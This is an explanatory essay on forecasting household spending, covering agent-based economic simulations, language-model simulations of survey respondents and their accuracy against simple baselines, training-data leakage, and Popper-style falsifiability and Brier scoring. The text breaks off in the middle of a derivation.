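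In each simulated quarter, the computer draws random shocks to expectations, exports, imports and government spending. Firms then seek loans and workers, and produce what they can with the staff, machines and materials they have. Customers visit firms in random order and are more likely to pick large or cheap ones. If firms run out of goods, customers leave some money unspent. When a firm's debts exceed its assets, it goes bankrupt, its workers lose their wages, and the bank can lend less to other firms.

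The computer adds up all the purchases to get household spending and GDP, updates everyone's bank balance, then repeats the process for the next quarter, up to twelve quarters ahead. Because chance affects who meets whom, the researchers ran the model 500 times from each starting point and used the average as the forecast.

Researchers restarted the model from each of 39 successive quarters, early 2010 to the third quarter of 2019, and compared each forecast with what happened.

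All households in the model spend the same fraction of their income and share the same expectations of growth, and random luck at the shops cancels out among nearly nine million people. The forecast of total spending therefore depends mostly on the shared expectations rather than on the detail of the population. These expectations come from a rule with two numbers in it.

### The Austrian trial

Poledna and colleagues compared their model with a DSGE model in the style of Smets and Wouters and with an AR(1) rule applied directly to spending growth. They measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses extra weight. The table shows their results for household spending, converted into percentage points.

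| Quarters ahead | AR(1) rule | DSGE model | Agent-based model | Agent-based model's gain over the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.60 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.83 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 0.79 | 1.16 | −0.02 |
| 8 | 1.93 | 1.19 | 1.70 | 0.23 |
| 12 | 2.74 | 1.40 | 2.20 | 0.54 |

The simulation of the whole population was slightly less accurate than the two-number rule up to a year ahead and more accurate two or three years ahead. The DSGE model, which has a single typical household, was the most accurate at every horizon. But none of these differences is statistically significant. Even three years ahead, where the DSGE model's error was about half the rule's, a gap that large would arise by chance 30% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

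For GDP, the agent-based model's error was between 2% smaller and 6% larger than the AR(1) rule's at every horizon. This similarity is not surprising, because the simulated people and firms also use an AR(1) rule to guess how fast the economy will grow.

The model's measured skill again depends heavily on the baseline. Poledna and colleagues also compared it with a vector autoregression (VAR), a statistical model that predicts several series, such as GDP, exports and interest rates, from one another's past values. Three years ahead, the VAR missed GDP by 5.8% and the agent-based model by 3.0%, a skill of 49%. The AR(1) rule missed by 2.9%, so most of the model's apparent success against the VAR reflects how badly the VAR did. In an earlier version of the work, *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (2020), Poledna, Miess and Hommes wrote that the model could "significantly outperform"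 VAR and DSGE models in the long run. The 2023 version says only that it can compete with them.

Trials in other countries have given mixed results. In *BeforeIT.jl*, Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues (2025) present free software that runs the model with eight million agents about 43 times as fast as the original program. They used it to test a variant of the model on many EU countries from 2010 to 2019. Four quarters ahead, the simulation forecast business investment more accurately than an autoregressive baseline in several countries, including the Netherlands and Bulgaria, but the baseline was often better for GDP and inflation. The simulation forecast household spending in Estonia very poorly, which Meligrana and colleagues attribute to a large structural change in the economy.

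### Thirty-eight countries

The strongest result for agent-based forecasting comes from *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024), which Farmer co-wrote. The paper extends the Austrian model to the 38 member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Each simulated person or firm represents 1,000 real ones. The synthetic population is grouped into households and matches survey data on age, income, wealth and debts. Households spend different shares of their income, try to smooth their spending over time, buy and rent homes, and take out mortgages.

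Unlike Poledna and colleagues, the team also tuned the model, choosing values for seven settings that data cannot supply directly, such as how far a firm lowers its production target when it is short of workers. The team ran the model many times with different values and trained neural networks to identify which ones gave results close to each country's real history up to early 2013. It then forecast up to three years ahead from 20 starting dates between 2013 and 2017.

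For household spending, the AR(1) rule's typical error was 0.7 points one quarter ahead, 1.1 points a year ahead and 1.2 points three years ahead. The tuned model's error was about 60% smaller at one quarter and about 40% smaller at one year and three years, a gain of 0.4 to 0.5 points at each horizon. On American spending, 0.4 points would be more than $80 billion a year. The original Austrian model, applied to the same countries, did 12% worse than the rule at one quarter and 22% worse at three years. Across all starting dates and five economic series, the tuned model had a lower error than the original in 33 of the 38 countries.

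A gain of 40% against a baseline that has proved so hard to beat deserves a close look, and there are several reasons to think that a working forecaster would gain less:

- The team reported the median error across countries and dates, which extreme cases hardly affect. A model could fail in every crisis and still have an excellent median.
- It scored each simulated run separately instead of scoring the average of the runs, which is what a forecaster would publish. If runs scatter around their average as widely as reality does, a single run misses by about 1.4 times (√2) as much as the average. A model whose runs vary less can then appear more accurate without having a better average forecast.
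- It picked the seven settings because they had the strongest effect on forecasting performance. If it judged this on the test years, part of the gain comes from hindsight.

The gain may still be real. Testing on 38 countries is an advance on testing on one, and a statistical comparison that penalises extra settings also favoured the new agent-based model over the older one in about 65% of cases. The most important next step is for the team to repeat the result with forecasts it publishes before the events.

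The model allows each firm to forecast growth for itself and to raise its own prices when its costs or sales rise. In all 38 countries, the best settings found by tuning had these features switched off, so firms relied on shared forecasts for their industry and for prices in general. Making firms more alike in these respects improved the forecast, which fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a total depends on what people have in common.

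Officials have nevertheless begun to use the model. Youngman, Lopes Alves and colleagues are adapting it with the British government to estimate how a limit on emissions for 2038 to 2042 would affect growth, jobs and inequality (*Agent-Based Macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget*, 2026). They call the model a prototype and admit that it lacks a market for government bonds. Their project compares policies, which Farmer always thought suited such models better than forecasting, and its accuracy will be much harder to check than that of a spending forecast.

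### Ordinary years and crisis years

A model that forecasts well in calm years but fails in a crisis is little more useful than assuming that growth will be the same as last year. Jaraiz reports his results for calm and crisis years separately, so they provide a useful test. His model has about 2,000 simulated workers and runs on a desktop computer. Its inputs are a single table of what each Austrian industry buys and sells in a year, the size of the workforce and the normal unemployment rate. Workers start firms when they see unmet demand, and firms close when they run out of money. Once the simulated economy settles into a pattern that matches the table, Jaraiz runs it for twelve more simulated months and uses its growth as the forecast for the following year.

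The next table compares his results for Austrian GDP with those of the seven institutions and the 2% rule, which come from the yearly figures in his draft.

| Average miss, one year ahead (points) | 2011 and 2016–2019 | 2012–2015 (debt crisis and aftermath) |
|---|---|---|
| Jaraiz's simulation | 0.42 | 2.22 |
| Average forecast of seven institutions | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| "Always 2%" | 0.40 | 1.40 |

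In the five ordinary years the simulation was about as accurate as the professional forecasters, even though it had no data on past growth. But a rule that always forecast 2% growth was just as accurate. Jaraiz gives the rule's error as 0.54 points because he measures it against a different release of the official growth figures. The simulation's whole advantage over the rule is therefore about as large as the difference between the two releases. In the crisis years the simulation missed by almost four times as much as the institutions did. Jaraiz's table only partly supports his claim that both failed by comparable amounts, and only for 2013, when the institutions missed by 1.3 points and the simulation by 2.7.

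He argues that the model forecasts what the economy would do without outside disturbances, and that the gap between forecast and outcome in crisis years measures the damage. This may be true, but it makes the model hard to fault, since any large miss becomes evidence of a disturbance. For Germany, he found an outside event in each of the nine years. The simulation overestimated growth every time, by 3.7 points on average, whereas a rule of always forecasting 2% would have missed by about 1 point. For Sweden, the simulation missed by 1.3 points on average and the rule by 0.9. Most of the difficulty for a forecaster is judging in advance whether next year will be ordinary.

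Cars Hommes and Sebastian Poledna, who worked on the Austrian model, built a version for the whole euro area to model crises. In it, firms borrow against the value of their assets. When asset values fall, firms can borrow less, so they invest less, which lowers other firms' sales and asset values. In their 2023 version, Hommes and Poledna started the model from data before the worst phase of the 2008–2009 recession, and it produced a severe slump without any outside shock, though a milder one than the real slump. When they also gave the model the actual collapse in exports, it matched the depth of the recession and the slow recovery. For 2020 they had to supply the effect of the lockdowns on each industry. The journal version, *Forecasting economic crises* (Hommes and Poledna, 2026), presents the work as a response to the failure of standard models in 2008.

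A simulation that falls into recession without an external shock would be an achievement, because a baseline of steady growth can never produce a recession. But Hommes and Poledna designed the model after 2008, and they included borrowing against assets because that crisis had shown how much it matters. The evidence would be much stronger if such a model predicted a recession that has not yet happened, with few false alarms before it.

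### What economists lack that weather forecasters have

Weather forecasters can test their methods every day, but an economist who forecasts a year ahead gets only one fully independent result a year for each country. The Philadelphia Fed's survey began in 1968, so it offers fewer than 60 such results. A weather service collects 60 separate five-day forecasts for a single city in 300 days. The Austrian trial had 39 starting quarters, but three-year forecasts that start one quarter apart cover almost the same events, and only three fit without overlapping between 2010 and 2019.

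This makes real improvements hard to detect. Suppose a new method is truly 0.1 points more accurate than an old one, and the difference between their errors varies by about 0.5 points from year to year. After *n* years, the average difference is uncertain by 0.5 ÷ √*n*, so it would take 100 years for the gain to be twice its uncertainty. Wiese and colleagues tested methods in 38 countries at once, which helps, but the results are not independent because a world recession reaches most of those countries in the same year.

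The data also arrive late and are then revised. Austria publishes the tables of what industries buy from each other four or five years after the events. Poledna and colleagues therefore used final, revised figures in all their tests, and say that testing with the data available at the time is future work. The competing models also used revised figures, so the comparison is fair, but a forecaster in 2012 could not have made these forecasts. A thermometer reading is available within minutes and seldom needs correcting by as much as the change it measures.

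Economists know even less about the starting state of individual households. No agency measures what each household has in the bank, how secure its jobs are and what it plans to buy, so modellers combine surveys, tax records and national totals that are not quite consistent. The Austrian model, for example, uses the number of economically inactive people from the 2011 census for all 39 starting dates. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona distinguish setting the starting state once from data assimilation, which means correcting a model's state repeatedly as new observations come in. Weather services do this several times a day. Economic modellers have only begun to try it with simulated households, and most still build the population once and run the model without correcting it.

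Modellers also have no agreed way to tune such models. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona cite a comparison across 41 models in which no tuning method clearly beat the rest. Modellers have only a few recessions, each with a different cause, from which to infer how much a worried household will cut its spending.

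## Can language models stand in for a population?

Some researchers now choose the actions of simulated households with a language model instead of written rules. A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. The researchers describe a household and its situation and ask the model what the household would do. People have written a great deal about money, jobs and bad news, so the model may give a sensible answer even about an event that no spending equation includes, such as a lockdown.

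### From a persona to a national total

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers build a synthetic population from survey or census data. They call the description of each artificial person a persona.
2. They give a persona to the language model together with a situation, such as a price rise or this month's news.
3. They ask for a choice from a fixed list. Some systems produce a probability for each option instead of a single answer.
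4. An ordinary accounting program works out what the choice does to the household's cash and debts. The researchers can then repeat the question for the next month.
5. They weight the answers and add them up. A persona that represents 10,000 real households counts 10,000 times.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *S2-MAS*, give an example in Chinese yuan. A household earns 6,000 a month, has 3,000 in cash, and usually spends 3,500 on essentials and 1,800 on other things. It wants to buy something that costs 20,000. It can wait, or borrow half or all of the price for two years at 5% interest. If the model chooses to borrow the full price, the accounting program records a cash balance of 3,700 at the end of the month and starts the repayments the next month.

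Researchers get personas from several sources. The largest collection, based on census-style statistics, comes from *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a project that tests digital products on simulated users. A program generated 8.3 billion personas, about as many as there are people alive, each with up to 1,290 traits. It chooses related traits together, so that a persona whose first language is English is not also described as speaking no English. In 400 test runs, the language model's behaviour matched the persona's assigned trait 91.5% of the time. This shows how well the model follows its description, but real people with the same trait may behave differently. The project ran only 18,189 trials, so almost none of the 8.3 billion personas have been used.

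Researchers can build a richer persona, often called a digital twin, from data about one real person. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered surveys in each person's place.

Other teams train the model further on recorded human choices. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues did this in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, using 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On experiments the model had not been trained on, the distribution of its answers matched people's 36% better than before the extra training. An earlier version of the paper reported a gain of 26%.

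### Twelve million simulated households

S2-MAS, from the University of Hong Kong, combines a large synthetic population with extra training. Li, Wang and colleagues built 500 million household personas from survey data and trained a small model, YN-mini, on 2.9 million examples of households' financial circumstances and answers. They then simulated the purchase decision described above with 12 million of the personas. Each persona made the decision twice, once with the price and credit limit both at 20,000 yuan and once with both at 30,000. The run took just under four hours on 14 processors.

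The model correctly predicted 74.6% of 240,458 survey answers that had been kept out of its training. Always guessing the most common answer to each question got 71.8% right, so the model was 2.8 points better and made about a tenth fewer errors. In a smaller test, the model's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 71.2% when the description of the person was removed, and to 69.6% when it was replaced with somebody else's.

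Larger general-purpose models, without the financial training, were less accurate than the guesser. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna got 62.1% right and the best of the others 68.9%. The comparison slightly favours the guesser, because it never predicts an unusual answer. On a score that weights rare and common answers equally, most of the larger models beat the guesser too.

Predicting survey answers is quite different from predicting spending, so Li, Wang and colleagues simulated 1,060 real urban households in China around the income-tax cut of October 2018 and compared the forecasts with the households' actual spending that year. They tested YN-mini and two larger models that they had trained on fewer examples, and also calculated what a perfectly rational household would do.

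| Method | Average miss per household (yuan) | Forecast of mean spending, against 99,301 observed | Change in spending caused by the tax cut (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational household | 53,128 | 6.5% too low | +250 |
| YN-Lite-4B | 53,990 | 8.8% too low | +503 |
| YN-master-9B | 51,312 | 19.7% too low | −904 |
| YN-mini | 72,430 | 16.9% too high | −2,006 |
| Earlier spending repeated | 52,421 | 25% too low | none |

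YN-master-9B had the smallest average miss per household, but it was only 2% smaller than the miss from assuming each household would spend what it had spent before. Its forecasts also tended to be low, so the misses did not cancel out and its forecast of mean spending was 19.7% too low. YN-mini, which did best on the survey questions, had by far the largest misses.

The 19.7% error doesn't measure the model alone, however, because each forecast used the household's earlier spending, about 6,200 yuan a month, for the first eight months of the year and simulated only the last four. Observed spending averaged about 8,300 yuan a month over the year. If households spent evenly, most of the shortfall came from the first eight months, and YN-master-9B was only about 9% too low in the months it simulated. On the same assumption, YN-mini's households spent twice as much as the real ones in the simulated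 months, and the rational household's total was close to the observed one because its overspending in those months offset the low figure for the first eight.

The last column of the table matters more to a government. The tax cut gave each household about 221 yuan over three months. Simulated households raised their spending by more than twice that amount with one model and reduced it with two others. A finance ministry that relied on these simulations could not tell whether a tax cut raises or lowers spending.

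The results also depended on the language of the question. In a test based on 207 household records, raising the price and the credit limit by half increased simulated spending by 17,148 yuan per household when the question was in English, and by 1,194 yuan when it was in Chinese. The model and the households' finances were the same in both. The simulation of 12 million households used English. It showed an average spending increase of 2,887 yuan per household, and Li, Wang and colleagues had no figure from real households to compare it with.

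### Nowcasting consumer confidence

Every month the University of Michigan asks a sample of Americans about their finances, the economy and whether it is a good time to buy large household items, and turns the answers into an index of consumer sentiment. The index's long published record makes it a better test than a hypothetical loan. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents ConsumerSim, a system that simulates the survey.

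ConsumerSim takes about 1,750 households a month from earlier rounds of the Michigan survey, with their real traits and answers. A language model, GPT-6-Luna, plays each one. It receives two undated summaries of the economic figures and front-page news, 30 days apart, and states which of them looks better for that household and whether the difference is large or small. Most households keep their old answers. A large difference gives a household about a 30% chance of changing an answer, and a small one about 2%. The program adds up the changes using the survey's own weights:

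this month's index = last month's published index + simulated change

The method therefore starts from the official figure and takes only the change from the simulation. When the researchers asked the model to rate a single month directly instead of comparing two, the typical error rose from 3.8 points to 24.5.

Lin and colleagues chose the system's settings on data up to December 2022 and kept the months from January 2023 to September 2026 for testing. The error in the table is the root mean squared error.

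| Method, United States, 2023–2026 | Error (index points) |
|---|---|
| ConsumerSim | 3.99 |
| Auto ARIMA, a standard time-series model that uses only past values of the index | 4.03 |
| Random forest, a machine-learning method given the same news | 4.20 |
| No change from last month | 4.27 |
| GPT-6-Luna asked for the index directly, without households | 4.42 |

ConsumerSim's errors were about 7% smaller than those of the no-change rule and 1% smaller than those of the time-series model, which uses no simulated people. But compared with the best alternative, its errors were 14% smaller in the European Union and 12% smaller in Japan.

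Its most striking result concerns sudden moves. In the ten months since 2014 when the American index moved most, ConsumerSim captured 46% of the change on average, and the best statistical baseline captured 8%. But six of those months fall in the period that the researchers used to choose the settings. Splitting their list at the start of 2023 gives a different picture:

| Largest monthly moves | Average size of move (points) | ConsumerSim's average error | Months in which it was the most accurate of eight methods |
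|---|---|---|---|
| Six between 2019 and 2022 | 10.9 | 6.3 | 6 of 6 |
| Four between 2023 and 2025 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 1 of 4 |

ConsumerSim's error was about 42% lower than that of a no-change forecast in the earlier months and about 15% lower in the later ones. Four months are too few to be sure the advantage has shrunk. The earlier months also include March and April 2020, when the news was so bad that there was little doubt which way the index would move.

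ConsumerSim is also a nowcast, meaning that it estimates how people feel now from what has just happened to them. Each simulated household receives the news up to its own interview date within the survey month. The time-series model uses only past values of the index, so it cannot react to a crash in the month when the crash happens. Lin and colleagues also report smaller errors than the baselines over three and six months, but they obtain those figures by adding up monthly changes, each estimated using that month's news. Using the system to predict consumer mood next autumn would therefore require a forecast of the news up to then.

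Official and simulated indexes of consumer sentiment both improve spending forecasts only slightly. When Lin and colleagues added the official index to a standard equation for forecasting spending on durable goods a year ahead, the forecast error fell by 5.4%. Using ConsumerSim's simulated index instead reduced the error by 6.2%.

The national error was the same with 200 simulated households as with the full 1,750. Removing the part of each persona that explains how the economy affects that household, for example through its shares or its mortgage, raised the error only from 3.84 to 3.85, but the system could no longer identify which groups had changed their minds. The accuracy of the national figure came almost entirely from a single reading of the news shared across households.

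A related system from some of the same researchers, *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), simulates firms as well as households. It includes 300 artificial manufacturers whose managers answer the monthly survey behind the American purchasing managers' index, a measure of whether factories are growing. Across 32 months after the language model's training data ended, the simulation's average error was 0.892 points, compared with 0.894 for the no-change rule. It predicted the direction of the monthly change correctly 58.6% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the market's consensus forecast. Those percentages match 17 and 15 correct predictions out of 29, and random guessing would get 17 or more right about 23% of the time.

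### Has the model already seen the answer?

A language model trained on text from 2024 may have learned what happened in 2020. If a researcher asks it to forecast consumer confidence in April 2020, it may give a good answer from memory. An equation fitted to data up to 2019 cannot do this, so language models need stricter tests than the older methods.

Lin and colleagues measured the problem in their own system. When they gave GPT-6-Luna a calendar date, it reproduced the Michigan index for that month with a typical error of 0.09 points, so ConsumerSim's households never receive a date. But the model could still name the exact month from the undated news summaries in 81% of attempts, and it gave the index to within 2.2 points on average.

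They then looked for signs that ConsumerSim's results depended on this knowledge. If they did, its advantage should be largest in the months that the model remembers best. They found the opposite:

| Months | ConsumerSim's error | Error of the no-change rule |
|---|---|---|
| 67 in which the model could state the index to within a point | 3.48 | 3.44 |
| 80 in which it could not | 3.85 | 4.73 |

This is good evidence that the system does not simply look up the index. It does not rule out help from descriptions of how people reacted to each event, which the model's training text probably also contained. A description of how frightened shoppers were in March 2020 would improve a simulated reaction to that month's news, but nobody will have such a description of the next crisis when it begins. The same doubt applies to the test from 2023 to 2026. Lin and colleagues kept those months out of the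 tuning, but the language model's training text seems to run until about the middle of 2026.

Only events after a model's training data end give a clean test. Zhang and colleagues report one for a version of the household simulation that uses an older model. From April to June 2026, its error was 3.10 points, against 3.98 for the best baseline. Three months is too short a period to prove much, but the test can be extended if researchers keep the old model and do not replace it with one whose training data include the outcomes.

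Li, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of leaked data by giving their models a note with statistics on how spending had later changed among the households in the study. The note changed the choices of YN-Lite-4B in 57 of 128 comparisons and those of YN-master-9B in 38. They say they have not established whether the 1,060 households also appeared in the data used to develop the models.

### Individuals, groups and too little variety

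Digital twins were meant to capture individuals, and Park and colleagues reported an encouraging result for twins built from interviews. People do not answer a survey the same way twice, so the researchers had participants repeat it two weeks later and scored each twin against the person's own consistency. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the twin gets 68% right, the twin scores 68 ÷ 80, or 85%. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twins averaged 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Twins given only a person's age, sex, race and politics scored about 71%, so the interviews added something, but much of the score came from facts that any census-style persona contains.

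A high score of this kind doesn't require much knowledge of the individual, because most people give the same answer to many survey questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with their human originals in preregistered studies, in which the researchers fixed the analysis in advance. An early version covered 19 studies and 164 outcomes. The correlation between a twin's answers and its original's was only about 0.2, so the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the humans' did. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a newer study that also found that digital twins do not yet reproduce the views of the people they represent.

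Lin and colleagues ran the cleanest test of predictions for both individuals and groups. They surveyed 1,034 Americans three times between September and November 2026, after their language model's training data ended, and used only the first round of answers to predict how answers would change over the next eight weeks. In that time Democrats won control of Congress and share prices fell sharply. Across 14 comparisons between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans or shareholders and other people, the simulation's predicted changes in the gap had a correlation of 0.93 with the actual changes, or 0.77 without the comparisons by party. For individuals the correlation was 0.089, which is better than chance but accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how people changed.

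Errors about individuals can cancel out in a total, but too little variety among the simulated people suggests that they may not. In the purchase experiment of S2-MAS, all 2,364,307 households headed by someone aged 65 or over put off the purchase under both credit limits. So did 99.96% of those headed by someone aged 55 to 64. Many older people are careful with credit, but it is hard to believe that none of more than two million households would borrow. Li, Wang and colleagues advise testing this behaviour against real data before using the simulation to forecast demand.

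Simulations can lose variety in at least two ways. The model may give every member of a group the group's typical behaviour, or the simulation may always choose the most probable option. If 60% of a certain kind of household would wait and 40% would buy, choosing the likelier option for each household reduces the simulated share of buyers from 40% to zero. Adding up the probabilities, as ConsumerSim does, avoids the second problem but not the first.

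A larger synthetic population does not help with either. All the personas get their decisions from the same model, so any mistake it makes about how pensioners borrow affects every simulated pensioner. Running all 500 million personas would not have changed the result for the over-65s.

### Predicting the effect of a change

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the participants' responses in 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects. The simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.85, and the predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. Accuracy was also high for unpublished experiments, whose results were unlikely to have been in the model's training data. The study has since appeared in *Nature* as *Large language models can predict results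 of social science experiments*, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

Correlation does not measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that the model's effects were about twice as large as the real ones. If three messages really raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points and a simulation gives 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect but every estimate is twice the true value. Such a simulation is good enough for choosing the best message, but a treasury could not use it to work out whether a rebate will add $50 billion or $100 billion to spending.

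Other collections of experiments have given weaker results. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of 156 experiments in psychology and management, in which the correlation was about 0.5. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects that the original experiments found, but they also produced a significant effect in up to 83% of the cases where the human experiments found none. If 20 of 100 policies work, a simulation with those rates would flag about 16 of the 20 and 66 of the other 80. A flagged policy would then have about a one in five chance of working, the same as a policy picked at random.

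Researchers often check a simulation by asking whether its answers look like those of real people. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) shows that this check is not enough to establish that a simulation can predict the effect of a treatment. The effect is the difference between two groups, and errors in the two can cancel out or add up. Suppose that 50% of households would buy a car without a rebate and 52% would with one. A simulation that gives 45% and 47% is five points too low for both groups but gets the two-point effect right. A simulation that gives 49% and 54% is closer for both groups but puts the effect at five points instead of two.

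Li and Ji tested this on an experiment that compared 11 ways of encouraging people to care about climate change, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. They compared three fairly old models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) with ordinary regression equations fitted to human answers.

| Average error (points on a 100-point scale) | Language models | Regression equations |
|---|---|---|
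| People's answers | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Effect of the interventions | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models predicted the answers nearly as accurately as the equations did, but their errors on the effects were twice as large. Across countries, accuracy on the answers was almost unrelated to accuracy on the effects, with a correlation of 0.10. Choosing the instructions that gave the most realistic answers increased the error in the effects in eight of nine cases. Two further experiments, in 12 and 27 countries, also showed no consistent link between realistic answers and accurate effects.

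Errors were larger for what people did than for what they thought. In the human data, the correlation between belief in climate change and action on it was 0.11. In one model's simulated data it was 0.39, and with some instructions 0.75. Simulated people tend to act on their views more consistently than real people do. This matters for forecasting spending, because households that say they intend to save more or buy a new car often don't. Newer models may do better, but the S2-MAS models, which Li, Wang and colleagues trained in 2026, still disagreed about whether a tax cut raises spending.

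### The case for carrying on

Supporters of the method accept many of these faults but expect progress. Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* quotes the researcher Jacy Reese Anthis, who thinks another year of work could bring substantial improvements, since even rough methods have produced promising results. The gains from training on recorded choices support his view, as does the late-2026 survey, in which the simulation predicted how groups would move apart following an election held after the model's training ended.

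Researchers who use language models this way can also point out that their method does not need a long record of similar events. Given a description of a lockdown, a language model can produce different answers for a waiter and a software engineer. Few other forecasting methods can do this, but testing how accurate the answers are will require several real shocks that happen after a model's training ends.

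Some researchers train models on people's recorded choices without using conversation. In *Economic World Model* (2026), Mi, Ming and colleagues trained household decision rules directly on survey records and placed them in a standard economic model. The simulated distribution of household spending overlapped with the real one by 94.9%. The one-year forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8% of the actual levels of output, consumption and productive capital. That means growth errors of up to about 0.8 percentage points, which is within the range of professional forecasters' errors in an ordinary year. The researchers say that sudden turns, such as the one in 2020, were harder to predict.

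A more modest use is to let simulations help human research instead of replacing it. Bickley notes that combining the model's predictions with those of human forecasters was more accurate than either alone, and suggests simulating several versions of a message before paying for a trial of the best. Hullman and colleagues favour what they call statistical calibration for studies that have to give a firm answer. In its simplest form, researchers put the same question to a large simulated sample and a small human one, and calculate

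estimate = average simulated answer + average of (human answer − simulated answer) in the human sample

If 60% of a million personas say they would spend a rebate, that figure can be corrected with a human sample. If 50% of the sample say they would spend it but the model predicted 58% for the same people, the model overestimates by 8 points, and the corrected estimate is 60 − 8 = 52%. This removes the model's average bias if the human sample is representative. The gain in precision depends on the correlation *ρ* between simulated and human answers. At best, adding the personas to a sample of *n* people makes the estimate as precise as one from *n* ÷ (1 − *ρ*²) people alone. For a sample of 1,000, that is about 2,800 people if the correlation is 0.8, but only about 1,040 if it is 0.2, as found for digital twins.

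Calibration also needs human answers to the same question, and these do not yet exist for a forecast of next year's spending. The best substitute is to correct the simulation using its errors from earlier years, which works only if those errors stay the same.

Investors are less hesitant than the researchers. Park co-founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour and announced in February 2026 that it had raised $100 million. The sum reflects how much demand its backers expect from firms that now pay for surveys and focus groups. Only published forecasts, checked against results, can show whether the simulations are accurate.

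## Can an imprecise forecast be proved wrong?

An exact forecast is easy to check. If astronomers announce that an eclipse will begin at 10:14 and it begins at 10:20, they were wrong. Most forecasts about populations come with a range or a probability, and nearly any outcome is compatible with "spending will probably grow by about 2%". A critic can therefore object that such forecasts are uninformative because they can never be proved wrong. Meteorologists face the same objection to "a 70% chance of rain", and they deal with it by scoring many forecasts together.

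### Popper's criterion

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (published in German in 1934) that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would refute it, although no number of white swans could prove it. In his essay *Science as Falsification*, Popper contrasted science with astrology. Astrologers could cite a huge mass of horoscopes and biographies, but they worded their predictions so loosely that the predictions could hardly fail. Einstein took a much greater risk, because his theory implied that the Sun bends starlight about twice as much as Newton's theory did, and the astronomers who measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919 could have found a different amount.

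Popper recommended testing a theory on predictions that do not follow from the accepted theory, and especially on those that contradict it. The same advice applies to spending forecasts, with a baseline in place of the accepted theory. If a model forecasts 2% growth and so does the rule "always 2%", a correct result is no evidence for the model. A forecast that spending will fall by 1% is a much harder test of the model.

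This criterion is hard to apply to probabilistic forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that spending will grow by more than 2%, and it grows by 1%. The forecaster can reply that the forecast left a 30% chance of growth of 2% or less. Popper admitted that probability statements are "impervious to strict falsification". He proposed that scientists agree, as a rule of method, to treat an extremely improbable result as if the hypothesis had ruled it out.

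Scientists have to choose the rule for rejecting a hypothesis before they see the result. Any exact sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million, so someone who decides afterwards which result counts as improbable can reject any hypothesis. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this by naming a rival hypothesis first. If the rival is that the coin favours heads, only a large number of heads counts against fairness. Rejecting fairness after 15 or more heads in 20 tosses would wrongly reject a fair coin about 2% of the time.

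Nobody has found a uniquely correct threshold. Particle physicists usually announce a discovery only if chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme about once in 3.5 million trials, while many social scientists accept one in 20. *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)* (2018), an extract from a book by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, connects Popper's view with that of the statistician Ronald Fisher, who wrote that experiments exist to give the facts a chance to disprove a hypothesis. By Mayo's own standard, a claim has passed a severe test only if it would probably have failed had it been false.

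### Scoring probabilities and ranges

Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, if a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on 70 of them, those forecasts were well calibrated. A forecast is sharper if its stated range is narrower or, when it gives the probability of an event, if that probability is closer to 0% or 100%. A good forecaster is as sharp as possible without losing calibration.

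The Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures both at once:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. In this invented example, two forecasters give the chance of a recession in each of five years.

| Year | Recession? | Forecaster A | A's score | Forecaster B | B's score |
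|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 2 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 4 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 5 | Yes | 20% | 0.64 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.16 | | 0.056 |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, since a recession came in one year out of five. But A gave no more warning in year 5, when the recession came, than in any other year. Forecaster B did give more warning that year, and has a score 65% lower.

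The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* but announces *p* expects a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

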